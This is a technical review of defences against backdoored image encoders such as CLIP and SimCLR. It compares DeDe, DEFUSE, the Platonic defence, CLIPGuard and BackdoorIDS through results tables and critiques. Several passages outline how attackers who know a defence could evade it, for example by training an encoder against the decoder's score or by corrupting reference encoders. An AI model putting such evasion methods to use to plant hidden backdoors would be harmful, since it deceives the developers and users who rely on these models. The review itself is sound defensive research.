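A developer who has only the finished encoder cannot filter its training data, but can check each input as it arrives. A triggered picture of a dog still looks like a dog, but a backdoored encoder gives it the embedding of the attacker's target, such as a truck. Some detectors use a decoder, a network that turns an embedding back into an image, and compare the result with the input. The decoder should return something like the original dog if the picture is clean, and a truck or a confused mixture if it carries the trigger.

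This comparison does not require triggered embeddings to be unusually dense, isolated or similar to each other, so it could catch attacks that hide them among clean ones. It also doesn't need access to the encoder's weights, but training the decoder takes many thousands of embeddings.

### DeDe: an embedding and a few patches

An embedding keeps only a small part of the information in an image, so a decoder that receives nothing else has to guess most of the details. Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, give the decoder some help by also showing it a few small patches of the input. The patches supply colours and textures, while the embedding supplies the subject. For an image $x$ and a suspect encoder $f$, the reconstruction is

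$$\hat{x} = h_d\big(f(x),\ h_e(M_\alpha \odot x)\big)$$

Here $M_\alpha$ is a random mask that hides a share $\alpha$ of the image, $h_e$ is a small network that encodes the visible patches, and $h_d$ is the decoder. Training keeps the suspect encoder fixed and adjusts $h_e$ and $h_d$ to minimise the squared difference between the pixels of $x$ and $\hat{x}$.

DeDe hides 90% of each image in training and 99% in testing, so the decoder depends more on the embedding in testing. If a 32×32 image is split into 64 patches, about six are visible in training and at most one in testing. The visible patches will usually miss the trigger or include only part of it. DeDe flags an input if its reconstruction error is more than 1.5 times the average error in training.

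The decoder's training images need no labels. They can come from the encoder's own training set, even if slightly under 1% of it is poisoned, or from a public dataset. Training on 50,000 images took a little over an hour on one GPU.

Hou and colleagues tested DeDe on contrastive encoders trained with SimCLR and on CLIP. Half of the test images carried a trigger. They trained one decoder on images from the dataset used to plant the backdoor and another on STL10, and compared both with ASSET, which had a clean subset of the data:

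| Attack | Encoder | AUROC, DeDe with matching data | AUROC, DeDe with STL10 | AUROC, ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | SimCLR | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CTRL | SimCLR | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.799 |
| DRUPE | SimCLR | 0.997 | 0.976 | 0.858 |
| Carlini and Terzis's patch attack | CLIP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.555 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP | 0.925 | 0.798 | 0.773 |

(This BadCLIP optimises a trigger for CLIP's image encoder. It is a different attack from the prompt-tuning one with the same name.)

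The result for DRUPE supports the basic idea, because that attack hides triggered embeddings among clean ones. The result for CTRL is less convincing. Hou and colleagues lowered the share of hidden pixels to 75% for this attack and added embeddings of random noise to the decoder's training, after observing that CTRL's triggered embeddings lay outside the usual region. A defender who did not know the attack would have no reason to make these changes.

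The figures also vary between tests. With the STL10 decoder, the AUROC for BadCLIP was 0.798 in the table but 0.936 in a second test, where only 1% of the images contained the trigger. AUROC should not depend on that percentage, and the difference is too large to come from sampling error alone.

Hou and colleagues also poisoned 1% of a downstream classifier's training data and used DeDe to filter both that data and the test images. The ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from at least 95% to below 5% for four of the five attacks, and from 98.3% to 30.5% for BadCLIP. But when the classifier's training data was clean, BadCLIP had an ASR of only 11.7% without a defence, so most of its success came from poisoning the classifier.

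Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in every case. This figure seems to leave out the clean images that DeDe wrongly rejected. With BadCLIP, DeDe flagged about 15% of clean images. Counting them all as errors would have lowered accuracy much further.

### What the patches give away

The reconstructions that Hou and colleagues show do not quite match the theory, because the decoder does not simply reproduce the target. Under DRUPE, the reconstructions of triggered images contain the trigger pattern. Under the patch attack on CLIP, they have grid-shaped gaps but otherwise resemble the input. The errors are still large enough to separate triggered images from clean ones.

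*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) argues that the patches are a weakness, because a decoder that can copy from the image relies less on the embedding. It tests this on 32×32 pictures of traffic signs by varying the trigger size. With a trigger of size 4, the reconstructions closely resembled the inputs and DeDe's AUROC fell to 0.824. The backdoor still worked, with an ASR of 96%.

DeDe may also raise more false alarms than its original results suggest. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested DeDe and found that it wrongly flagged 18% to 30% of clean images, depending on the attack.

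### The likelihood argument

Chen and colleagues designed DEFUSE, a detector whose decoder gets the embedding and no patches. Its starting point is Bayes' rule. Let $z = f(x)$ be the embedding of an image $x$. The probability that $x$ carries a trigger is

$$P(\text{triggered} \mid x, z)\ \propto\ P(x \mid \text{triggered}, z)\; P(\text{triggered} \mid z)$$

They treat the last factor as a constant. The factor before it is the likelihood of the image, given its embedding, if a trigger is present, which a defender cannot estimate without triggered images. But the defender can train a generative model on clean images to estimate $P(x \mid \text{clean}, z)$, the likelihood of the image if there is no trigger. When $z$ is a typical truck embedding, this likelihood should be much higher for a picture of a truck than for a picture of a dog, so a low value suggests a trigger.

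This is a reason to try the score, but not proof that it is right. The full rule compares the likelihoods with and without a trigger, and an unusual clean image can have a low likelihood under both. The last factor also isn't really constant, because triggered embeddings gather near the target, which makes an embedding in that region more suspicious than one elsewhere.

### Why the exact pixels are lost

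Estimating the likelihood of an exact image proved impractical. Hugging Face's *DEFUSE checkpoints* page lists the CLIP encoder's embedding as 512 numbers, whereas a 224×224 colour image has 150,528. The encoder pools information from the whole image into this one vector and loses much of the detail about position, background and texture. Many different images therefore have almost the same embedding, and a decoder cannot determine which of them was the input. When Chen and colleagues tried an existing decoder on several CLIP encoders, it could not reproduce the original images faithfully.

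Pixel distance is also a poor way to judge a reconstruction that gets the subject right. If the decoder returns the same breed of dog in a different pose, most pixels will differ from those in the original image.

High resolution makes this worse. Suppose the differences between two images at their $n$ pixel values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The squared distance between the images then has mean $n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2n}$, so its relative spread is $\sqrt{2/n}$. That is 2.6% for a 32×32 colour image and 0.4% for a 224×224 one. At the larger size, nearly all pairs are almost the same distance apart, so distance is little help in identifying which images match. Chen and colleagues use a similar result to argue against pixel distances. The effect is weaker in real images, though, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

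### Generating an image with the same subject

In DEFUSE, the reconstruction only needs to show the same kind of thing as the input. The method starts from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a public diffusion model that generates images from text. To train such a model, developers add random noise $\epsilon$ to an image and teach a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict that noise. The trained model can then generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, with the text prompt influencing each step.

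DEFUSE replaces the text with the suspect encoder's embedding. A learned matrix $W$ converts the embedding $z$ into four vectors, which take the place of the prompt. Fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, zW)\big\|_2^2\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the image after adding noise up to step $t$. The fine-tuning changes only $W$ and most of the cross-attention layers, the part of the network through which a prompt affects the image. The rest of SDXL stays as it was, so the model keeps what it has already learned about natural images. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and kept the other 100 for testing image-only encoders.

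To check an input, DEFUSE generates a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from its embedding. It then runs both images through a reference encoder $\phi$ and computes

$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(\hat{x})\big)$$

The default reference encoder is DINOv2, a public self-supervised image encoder. DEFUSE flags the input if the score is below a threshold, 0.1 by default. The best threshold differs between datasets, so Chen and colleagues suggest estimating it from the DINOv2 similarity of the reconstructions with a linear formula. In their tests, the formula accounted for about two thirds of the variation.

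Fine-tuning gave an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for a version that needs no training. That version converts the image embedding into a text embedding that SDXL can already use. Twenty generation steps were enough to reach the best performance.

### Choosing how to compare the images

Chen and colleagues then compared six ways of scoring the reconstructions. SSIM measures similarity in local brightness, contrast and structure. The caption score uses a large vision-language model to describe the images in words and CLIP to measure how well words and images match. The table gives the AUROC of each score:

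| Score | Patch backdoor in CLIP | CTRL | BadEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.735 | 0.605 | 0.689 |
| SSIM | 0.660 | 0.682 | 0.628 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.694 | 0.842 | 0.682 |
| Caption score | 0.958 | 0.831 | 0.890 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.981 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| DINOv2 similarity | 0.997 | 0.902 | 0.931 |

For the CLIP backdoor, replacing pixel distance with DINOv2 similarity raises the AUROC from 0.735 to 0.997. This shows that pixel distance is the wrong score for DEFUSE's reconstructions, which are not meant to match pixel by pixel. Pixel distance can still work with another decoder, since DeDe used it to separate the same type of attack perfectly in its own test.

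CLIP is a strong encoder, but CLIP similarity did worse than pixel distance on two of the three attacks. Combining two scores did not improve on DINOv2 alone, but that comparison puts the combinations at a disadvantage because each used a single fixed threshold per score, whereas the AUROC of an individual score covers all thresholds.

Objects seem to matter most for recognising a mismatch. When Chen and colleagues changed the captioning prompt to request the five main objects in the image, the caption score's AUPRC rose from 0.904 to 0.938.

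Some clean images are still hard to reconstruct. Across 150,000 images from CC3M, those with the lowest DINOv2 similarity tended to show crowded scenes, several objects, or text and symbols. Those with the largest pixel errors had strong contrast and busy textures. Adding a trigger to these difficult images still lowered their similarity substantially. However, a single threshold will tend to flag crowded clean scenes more often than simple ones.

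### Cleaning the input and the training data

The same diffusion model can try to remove a trigger as well as detect it. DEFUSE adds noise to the input, up to 30% of the way to pure noise, and then removes it again. The result replaces the original image. This purification had the following effect on triggered images:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
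| Patch backdoor in CLIP | 95.2% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| BadCLIP | 88.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.4% |

Purification mostly stops the attacker from getting the chosen class, but it rarely restores the correct one. After purification, the backdoored CLIP model classified about 70% of the triggered images as neither the target class nor the correct class. Its accuracy was 22.0% on purified images, compared with 62.9% on clean images. One possible reason is that the purified image is still generated from the corrupted embedding. For most applications, rejecting a flagged image would be safer than trusting its purified version.

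A trainer can also use DEFUSE to filter training data. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1% of the data poisoned and let the filter remove at most 10% of the data. They then added PatchSearch's last step, which trains a classifier on the most suspicious images. This version used 10,000 clean images.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | Poisoned samples found by DEFUSE | ASR after DEFUSE | Poisoned samples found with the classifier | ASR with the classifier |
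|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSLBKD | 51.2% | 43.8% | 49.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| BadEncoder | 84.1% | 39.4% | 87.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Patch backdoor in CLIP | 95.2% | 92.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| BadCLIP | 88.9% | 73.4% | 73.1% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

On its own, DEFUSE removed the backdoor in only one of the four cases. Its scores were accurate enough to provide good examples for the classifier, which then found almost all the poisoned data. However, this extra step requires 10,000 images that are certainly clean, which a trainer with unchecked web data may not have. The results for BadEncoder and BadCLIP have limited practical use, because an attacker who controls training would not let a defender filter the data first.

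### Attackers who know about the decoder

An attacker can add faint noise to a triggered image to make its reconstruction look more consistent. Chen and colleagues simulated this with full access to the encoder, the diffusion model and DINOv2. They used 20 steps of optimisation to find a change $\delta$ that maximises DEFUSE's score for $x + \delta$, with no pixel value changing by more than 16/255. They plotted the scores of 50 random images and reported an AUROC of 0.78. Adding random noise with variance 0.1 to the perturbed images before scoring them brought the AUROC back up to 0.90.

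The random noise probably disrupts a perturbation that has to be precise. An attacker who expected the noise could optimise the perturbation over many noisy copies of the image, so the recovery to 0.90 may not hold against that attack.

The simulated attack also has the wrong objective, because a real attacker would want both a high consistency score and a successful attack. The simulation maximises only the score, with nothing to keep the embedding near the target. The easiest way to make a triggered dog image consistent with its reconstruction may be to move its embedding back towards those of dogs, which would undo the backdoor.

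Perturbing inputs is a weaker test than training an encoder to evade the defence. In the perturbation test, the backdoor is already in place and the attacker can change only the image. An attacker who controls training could build a similar decoder and add its score to the encoder's loss. The encoder could then learn triggered embeddings that a downstream classifier assigns to the target class but that still decode into something like the input. These two aims conflict, though perhaps not completely, because a classifier may rely on only a few directions in the embedding space. DRUPE does not show whether this attack would work, since its training does not involve a decoder.

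*SoK* (2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, found that researchers almost never test them against attackers who know the defence.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Both detectors depend on the decoder learning the normal relation between images and embeddings. If its training data includes triggered images, it could learn to reconstruct images of dogs with the trigger from target embeddings. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding up to 30,000 poisoned samples to the decoder's training data, about 3.3% of the total, and found no significant effect on detection. They suggest that SDXL's earlier training limits how much it learns from the poisoned samples.

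The geometry of the attack may help too, because if all triggered images have nearly the same embedding, no decoder can learn which image produced a given embedding, however many examples it gets. This would help less against attacks that leave some of the original content in the embedding, as Li and colleagues found CTRL does. That could explain why DEFUSE detects CTRL less reliably than the patch backdoor in CLIP.

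The target must also look different from the input for detection to work. In the main tests of DEFUSE, the target was "banana" for CLIP and "lorikeet", a kind of parrot, for image-only encoders, and few test images resemble either. An attacker who wanted one person's face to pass for another's, or one traffic sign for a similar one, would produce a much smaller mismatch. DINOv2 might give the input and the reconstruction a high similarity because both show a face.

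DEFUSE's results on specialised images do not remove this concern. With a decoder fine-tuned only on ImageNet, it had an AUROC of 0.90 on chest X-rays, 0.98 on close-up images of skin lesions and about 0.95 on two sets of aerial photographs. A banana looks very different from any of these, but a medically harmful backdoor might move an X-ray with a small lesion towards the embedding of a healthy one, and the reconstruction would still be a chest X-ray. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports that foundation models' embeddings of chest X-rays lose the signal of small lesions. A reference encoder with the same limitation could miss the difference.

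Finally, DEFUSE depends on the reference encoder being trustworthy. If DINOv2 had a backdoor with the same trigger and target as the suspect encoder, it would embed the triggered dog as a banana, the decoder would generate a banana, and the two embeddings would match, so DEFUSE would miss the attack. If DINOv2's backdoor had a different target, the embeddings would still differ and DEFUSE would probably flag the input. The failure therefore requires matching backdoors, which could arise if both encoders were trained on the same poisoned web pages. A defender with a trustworthy encoder can also compare it with the suspect encoder directly, without generating an image.

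### When triggered inputs are rare

In most of DeDe's tests, half of the images carried a trigger. A deployed system might receive one triggered image in 10,000, or none for months. In Hou and colleagues' test with 1% triggered images, DeDe found 84.0% of those with BadCLIP's trigger and wrongly flagged 19.4% of the clean ones. Suppose that a service with the same error rates receives a million images, 100 of them triggered:

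| | Triggered images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 84 | about 194,000 |
| Accepted | 16 | about 806,000 |

Only about one flagged image in 2,300 carries the trigger, even though the AUROC in this test was 0.903. If the service rejected every flagged image, it would turn away almost a fifth of its legitimate inputs. At the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 19.4% to about 0.008% for half of the flagged images to carry the trigger.

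DEFUSE would have the same difficulty on chest X-rays, where it found 87% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more triggered images through.

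## Checking an embedding against other encoders, image regions and masked copies

DeDe and DEFUSE generate a reconstruction to check whether an embedding fits its image. Other consistency tests, also applied while the encoder is in use, instead compare the embedding with those that independent encoders produce for the same image, or with those that the suspect encoder produces for partly masked copies.

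### Why independent encoders should agree

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) bases a detector on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that large encoders arrange images in increasingly similar ways, even when they are trained on different data and with different objectives, because they all learn about the same world.

Two encoders can agree on which images are neighbours without sharing coordinates, so directly comparing their embeddings by cosine similarity would be meaningless. Chen and colleagues instead measured how much pairs of encoders agree on neighbours. All the image-understanding models they compared on ImageNet agreed substantially, whereas untrained copies of the same networks scored below 0.01. The agreement therefore comes from training rather than from similar network designs.

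This result describes averages over many images. A detector needs a stronger result, because it must determine whether the embeddings of a single image are consistent with each other.

### Learning which embeddings belong together

The defence feeds a network the suspect encoder's embedding $z^s$ and the embeddings $z^{r_1}, \dots, z^{r_K}$ from $K$ reference encoders. The network outputs a number called the energy, which should be low when the embeddings could all come from the same image and high otherwise.

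The network first converts every embedding to a vector of the same length. A transformer then processes the vectors together, so that each can influence the others. If $h^s$ and $h^{r_k}$ are the resulting vectors, the energy $E$ is given by

$$-E = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\left(h^s, h^{r_k}\right) + \beta$$

where training sets the numbers $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta$ along with the rest of the network.

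For training, the defender runs clean images through all the encoders. The embeddings of one image form a matched set. Swapping in embeddings from other images gives mismatched sets, four for each matched one by default. With $\mathrm{sig}(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the loss for one matched set and $M$ mismatched ones is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \mathrm{sig}(-E) - \sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\left(1-\mathrm{sig}(-E_m)\right)$$

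If the matched set has an energy of −2, then $\mathrm{sig}(2) = 0.88$ and the set adds 0.13 to the loss. A mismatched set with an energy of 1 adds 0.31. Training lowers the energy of matched sets and raises the energy of mismatched ones.

The defender needs clean images and trustworthy reference encoders, but no labels, triggered images or access to the suspect encoder's weights. As reference encoders, Chen and colleagues used DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2, a public image-text model similar to CLIP. They trained the network on ImageNet photographs that were not used in the poisoning.

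### Correcting the embedding

A second version of the network can repair an embedding. In training, the defender adds random noise $\epsilon$ of strength $\sigma$ to a clean embedding, and the network $D$ learns to recover the original with the help of the references:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(\sigma)\left\|D\left(z^s+\sigma\epsilon,\ z^{r_1},\dots,z^{r_K},\ \sigma\right)-z^s\right\|_2^2\right]$$

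The weight $\lambda(\sigma)$ balances the noise levels. Tweedie's identity links this denoiser to the distribution of clean embeddings. If $\tilde z$ is the noisy embedding, $(D-\tilde z)/\sigma^2$ is the direction in which an embedding's probability given the references increases fastest.

In a one-dimensional example, suppose clean embeddings of images like this one follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1. For a noisy value of 1 with $\sigma = 1$, the best guess at the original is 2, halfway between the observed value and the mean. The direction is (2 − 1)/1 = 1, which points towards 3. When the suspect embedding fits a truck and the references fit a dog, the same calculation should move the suspect embedding towards the embeddings of dogs. The defence repeats this calculation over 20 steps and passes the result to the existing classifier.

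### What the two propositions guarantee

Chen and colleagues support the detector with two propositions, both of which compare matched sets of embeddings with random mismatches. In a mismatch, the suspect encoder embeds one clean image and the reference encoders embed another.

The first proposition concerns an ideal energy, $E^\star = -\log p(z^s \mid z^r) + \psi(z^r)$. Here $z^r$ stands for all the reference embeddings, and $\psi$ can be any function of them, since it has the same average for matched and mismatched sets. Let $S$ be the suspect encoder's embedding of a random clean image and $R$ the references' embeddings. The difference in average energy is then

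$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^\star] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^\star] = I(S;R) + \mathbb{E}_R\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_S \,\|\, P_{S\mid R}\right)\right] \ge I(S;R)$$

The first term is the mutual information between $S$ and $R$. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and cannot be negative.

For example, suppose that an embedding can only mean "animal" or "vehicle", that both are equally common, and that the encoders agree on 90% of images. Agreement has an energy of −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and disagreement has an energy of −ln 0.1 = 2.30. Matched sets have an average energy of 0.33, while random mismatches, which agree half the time, average 1.20. The difference of 0.88 is the sum of 0.37 from mutual information and 0.51 from the divergence. Both terms would be zero if the references carried no information about the suspect encoder's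 embedding.

A difference in averages does not make a detector reliable, because the two groups can still overlap. The second proposition therefore limits their spread. It assumes that energies in both groups fall off around their averages at least as quickly as a normal distribution with standard deviation $\kappa$. If $\gamma > 0$ is the difference between the averages and the threshold is halfway between them, each error rate is at most $e^{-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2}$, and

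$$\mathrm{AUROC} \ge 1 - 2e^{-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2}$$

The appendix gives a tighter bound, $1 - e^{-\gamma^2/4\kappa^2}$. The table compares both bounds with the AUROC a detector would have if the energies were exactly normally distributed.

| Difference in averages | Main bound | Tighter bound | Normal distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\kappa$ | Below 0 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| $4\kappa$ | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
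| $6\kappa$ | 0.98 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |

The main bound is very loose. A difference of four times the spread guarantees an AUROC of only 0.73, although such a detector would probably be almost perfect. More importantly, it is hard to satisfy the assumption about the spread in a way that gives a strong guarantee. Chen and colleagues note that the assumption holds automatically if the energy stays between two limits $a$ and $b$, with $\kappa = (b-a)/2$. Their detector meets this condition because cosine similarities are bounded. But two averages between $a$ and $b$ can differ by at most $b-a = 2\kappa$, so the guarantee in this case is never better than the one in the first row. A stronger guarantee requires evidence that the energies are much less spread out than their limits allow.

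### Why a triggered input is not a random mismatch

The propositions would apply directly if a trigger replaced an image's embedding with that of a randomly chosen clean image. But the attacker chooses the target, and most attacks send every triggered input to the same region of the embedding space. If that region contains no clean embeddings, which is possible, training has not determined the energy the network assigns there.

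A target close to the true subject is a problem here, as it is for DEFUSE. As an invented example, suppose the references identify an image as a "yield" sign, and the suspect encoder's embedding fits "yield" with probability 0.9, a similar warning sign with probability 0.08 and a banana with probability 0.0001. The corresponding energies are 0.1, 2.5 and 9.2. Random mismatches mostly resemble the banana case, but a trigger that turns "yield" into the similar sign produces an energy that a blurred or unusual clean image could easily reach. A threshold that catches this trigger would therefore also raise many false alarms.

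A test on adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to mislead a model that has no backdoor, shows this weakness. The detector had an AUROC of 0.92 against PGD, which repeatedly changes an image, within a fixed limit, to move it away from its correct class. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, the AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. A backdoor with a nearby target may be similarly hard to detect.

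The propositions apply better to attacks that hide triggered embeddings among clean ones. An attack that copied the whole distribution of clean embeddings but ignored each image's content would produce exactly the random mismatches that the propositions describe.

### Results on real backdoors

Chen and colleagues tested seven attacks on an image-only encoder and two on CLIP. The table gives the average AUROC of each detector. Decomp examines an encoder's internal components, and another group designed the density filter for CLIP's training data.

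| Detector | Image-only encoder | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Decomp | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Beatrix | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Platonic defence | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| DeDe | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Density filter | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The Platonic defence is the only detector that scores above 0.9 in both columns, though it is not the best in either. On the image-only encoder, its AUROC was 0.99 for DRUPE and CTRL but 0.84 for two of the other attacks. The density filter's score of 0.31 means that triggered images tended to have denser neighbourhoods than clean ones, the reverse of the pattern in CLIP. This result is consistent with the tight clusters that Li and colleagues found in image-only encoders.

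In another of the paper's experiments, the same detector has an AUROC of 0.9999 for a patch backdoor in CLIP and 0.9988 for the Noisy-Alignment attack, much higher than the 0.95 for each in the main comparison. The higher values appear beside the measured energy difference between matched and mismatched sets, so they probably describe random mismatches. If so, real triggers are noticeably harder to detect than the cases in the propositions.

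The denoiser's results are more impressive:

| Encoder | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy on triggered images before | Accuracy on triggered images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only | 99.2% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 66.5% |
| CLIP | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 54.8% |

Noisy-Alignment was the hardest attack to correct, with an ASR of 18.2% after correction. Correction restores the right class for most triggered images, which purification by reconstruction rarely does. Chen and colleagues tested such purification by adjusting embeddings until DeDe's decoder reproduced the input better. Against BadEncoder, strong adjustments reduced the ASR from 100% to zero, but accuracy on triggered images never exceeded 0.2%. DeDe's reconstruction error can indicate that an embedding is wrong, and the reference encoders add information about what it should have been.

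With the denoiser, the backdoored CLIP encoders had an average clean accuracy of 64.0%. Without it, they scored 50.0% and 47.2% on a sample of 1,000 images. Removing a backdoor should not improve clean accuracy this much, so the denoiser seems to add knowledge from the references and from its own training on ImageNet. The test images also come from ImageNet, so the denoiser could perform much worse on other kinds of image, such as medical scans.

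### When a reference encoder has the same fault

Chen and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows about the defence and has access to the reference encoders. They added AIMv2 and VLM2Vec to bring the number of references to four, then let the backdoor corrupt some of them.

| Corrupted references | Accuracy on triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 58.9% | 0.0% |
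| SigLIP2 | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| AIMv2 and VLM2Vec | 52.7% | 0.5% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 4.1% | 70.3% |
| DINOv2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The defence depends on SigLIP2 being clean, not on a majority of the references being clean. Corrupting SigLIP2 alone raised the ASR to 25.7%, and the ASR was at least that high in every combination that included it. When SigLIP2 was clean, the ASR was at most 3.9%, even with three other references corrupted. Adding references therefore gives limited protection if the network has learned to rely on one of them.

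In every combination tested, accuracy on clean and triggered images differed by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the corrected embedding came almost entirely from the references rather than from the suspect encoder. If so, the defence mostly translates trusted embeddings into a form that the existing classifier can use. This is valuable if the classifier is hard to replace. A developer who can build a new classifier could avoid the risk by using a trusted encoder from the start, or by distilling its knowledge into the suspect encoder.

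The experiment shows what happens when the references are wrong, but it does not cover an attacker who trains the suspect encoder to agree with them by adding the energy to its training loss. This attack is the counterpart of training an encoder against DEFUSE's decoder.

### Hiding one region at a time

A defender without a reference encoder can compare the image with altered copies of itself. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents CLIPGuard, which looks for a small region with an unusually large effect on the embedding, then replaces that region.

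CLIPGuard divides the image into a grid, hides one cell at a time and measures the distance between each masked copy's embedding $e_i$ and the original image's embedding $e_0$, $\Delta_i = \|e_i - e_0\|_2$. For embeddings of length 1, this distance is $\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$, where $\cos$ is their cosine similarity. Suppose the embeddings of a dog photo with and without the trigger have a cosine similarity of 0.28. Hiding the trigger then moves the embedding by 1.2. Hiding the dog's tail leaves the trigger active, and if the masked copy's embedding has a similarity of 0.99 with the original, it has moved by only 0.14.

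The Segment Anything Model, a public tool for outlining objects, then divides the most sensitive cells into segments. CLIPGuard fills in each segment $s$ with plausible background and calculates

$$\mathrm{Score}(s) = \alpha\,\Delta e_s + \beta\,\Delta\mathrm{Sim}_s$$

Here $\Delta e_s$ is the shift in the embedding, $\Delta\mathrm{Sim}_s$ is the average drop in similarity to the text prompts that best matched the original image, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are hyperparameters. A segment scores highly if removing it moves the embedding and weakens the original prediction. CLIPGuard permanently fills in every segment that scores above a threshold, using Stable Diffusion for detailed images and a simpler algorithm for small ones. It also stores the segment embeddings so it can recognise a recurring trigger.

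The defender needs only CLIP's embeddings and their similarities to text prompts, but the threshold for sensitive cells depends on the dataset, so choosing it presumably takes some sample images. An 8×8 grid adds 64 embeddings per image, plus more for the segments. With this grid, the defence took 0.16 seconds per image on STL10 and 0.95 seconds on a ten-class ImageNet subset. Segmenting the whole image took 3 and 8 seconds respectively and left a similar attack success rate, so the grid's main benefit is speed.

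Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested CLIPGuard on encoders for which 10% of the fine-tuning images carried a trigger. They used four older kinds of trigger (patches, overlays, physical objects and changes that keep the original label) and three newer attacks, one of which writes misleading words on the image:

| Test images | Attacks | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
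|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | Older | 98.4% | 3.2% | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| STL10 | Newer | 96.6% | 3.5% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| ImageNet subset | Older | 98.1% | 4.2% | 58.3% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet subset | Newer | 97.4% | 3.2% | 58.1% | 55.0% |

CLIPGuard loses clean accuracy because its score does not distinguish a trigger from the main object. In a clean photograph of a small dog on a beach, removing the dog also moves the embedding and weakens the prediction, so only the thresholds prevent CLIPGuard from painting over the dog.

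The reported clean accuracy of 58% is puzzlingly low for an ImageNet subset with ten easily distinguished classes. For the physical trigger on that subset, two tables give the same ASR with the defence but different clean accuracies, 52.4% and 58.4%. The paper presents CLIPGuard as better than existing black-box defences, but mainly compares it with methods that retrain the model or use its internals. The large reduction in ASR may well be real, but it needs an independent test.

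A trigger with several copies should defeat this method. If the attacker puts the same patch in two corners and either one is enough to activate the backdoor, hiding a single cell leaves a working trigger, so no region looks especially sensitive. An overlay across the whole image should cause the same problem, but CLIPGuard reduced the ASR of overlay triggers to about 6%, possibly because it filled in large parts of those images. The next method relies on the fact that a spread-out trigger can normally survive the loss of one small region.

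### Hiding more and more of the image

BackdoorIDS, by Huang and colleagues, hides an increasing share of the image and tracks how the embedding changes. The embedding of a clean image depends on many features, so it should change gradually. In a triggered image, the embedding depends mostly on the trigger, so it should hardly move at first, then jump once enough of the trigger is hidden for the rest of the image to determine the embedding.

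The method divides the image into 256 patches and hides them one by one in random order, which gives a sequence of embeddings. It keeps only the first three quarters of the sequence, because even a clean image's embedding becomes unstable when little of the image remains. It calculates the average cosine distance $\tilde P$ between the first five embeddings and runs DBSCAN on all the embeddings it kept, with a radius of $s \times \tilde P$. The method classifies the image as clean if DBSCAN finds one cluster and as carrying a trigger if it finds more than one.

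Suppose $s = 5$ and the first five embeddings of a clean image are 0.004 apart on average. The radius is then 0.02, and if later consecutive embeddings are also about 0.004 apart, DBSCAN puts them all in one cluster. For a triggered image, the average might be 0.0002 and the radius 0.001. When the trigger stops working, the embedding moves much further than 0.001, so DBSCAN no longer puts the whole sequence in one cluster.

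In this example, the small radius matters as much as the jump. After the trigger fails, the embeddings move in steps of about 0.004, as they do for a clean image, and DBSCAN cannot join points that far apart. A clean image could cause a false alarm in the same way if the first few hidden patches all fall on plain background. In a photograph that is 60% clear sky, four random patches all land on the sky about 13% of the time.

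BackdoorIDS needs no clean images, reference encoder or training. The defender does have to choose $s$, which Huang and colleagues set to 5 for small encoders and 50 for CLIP and for LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They tested it with 5% of the inputs triggered and counted every flagged clean image as an error when computing clean accuracy:

| Attack | Triggered inputs found | Clean inputs wrongly flagged | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
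|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.8% | 17.4% | 99.5% | 4.5% | 79.1% | 65.7% |
| DRUPE | 82.8% | 19.2% | 83.1% | 7.6% | 75.0% | 56.0% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 99.6% | 6.9% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 100.0% | 4.1% | 61.4% | 46.9% |

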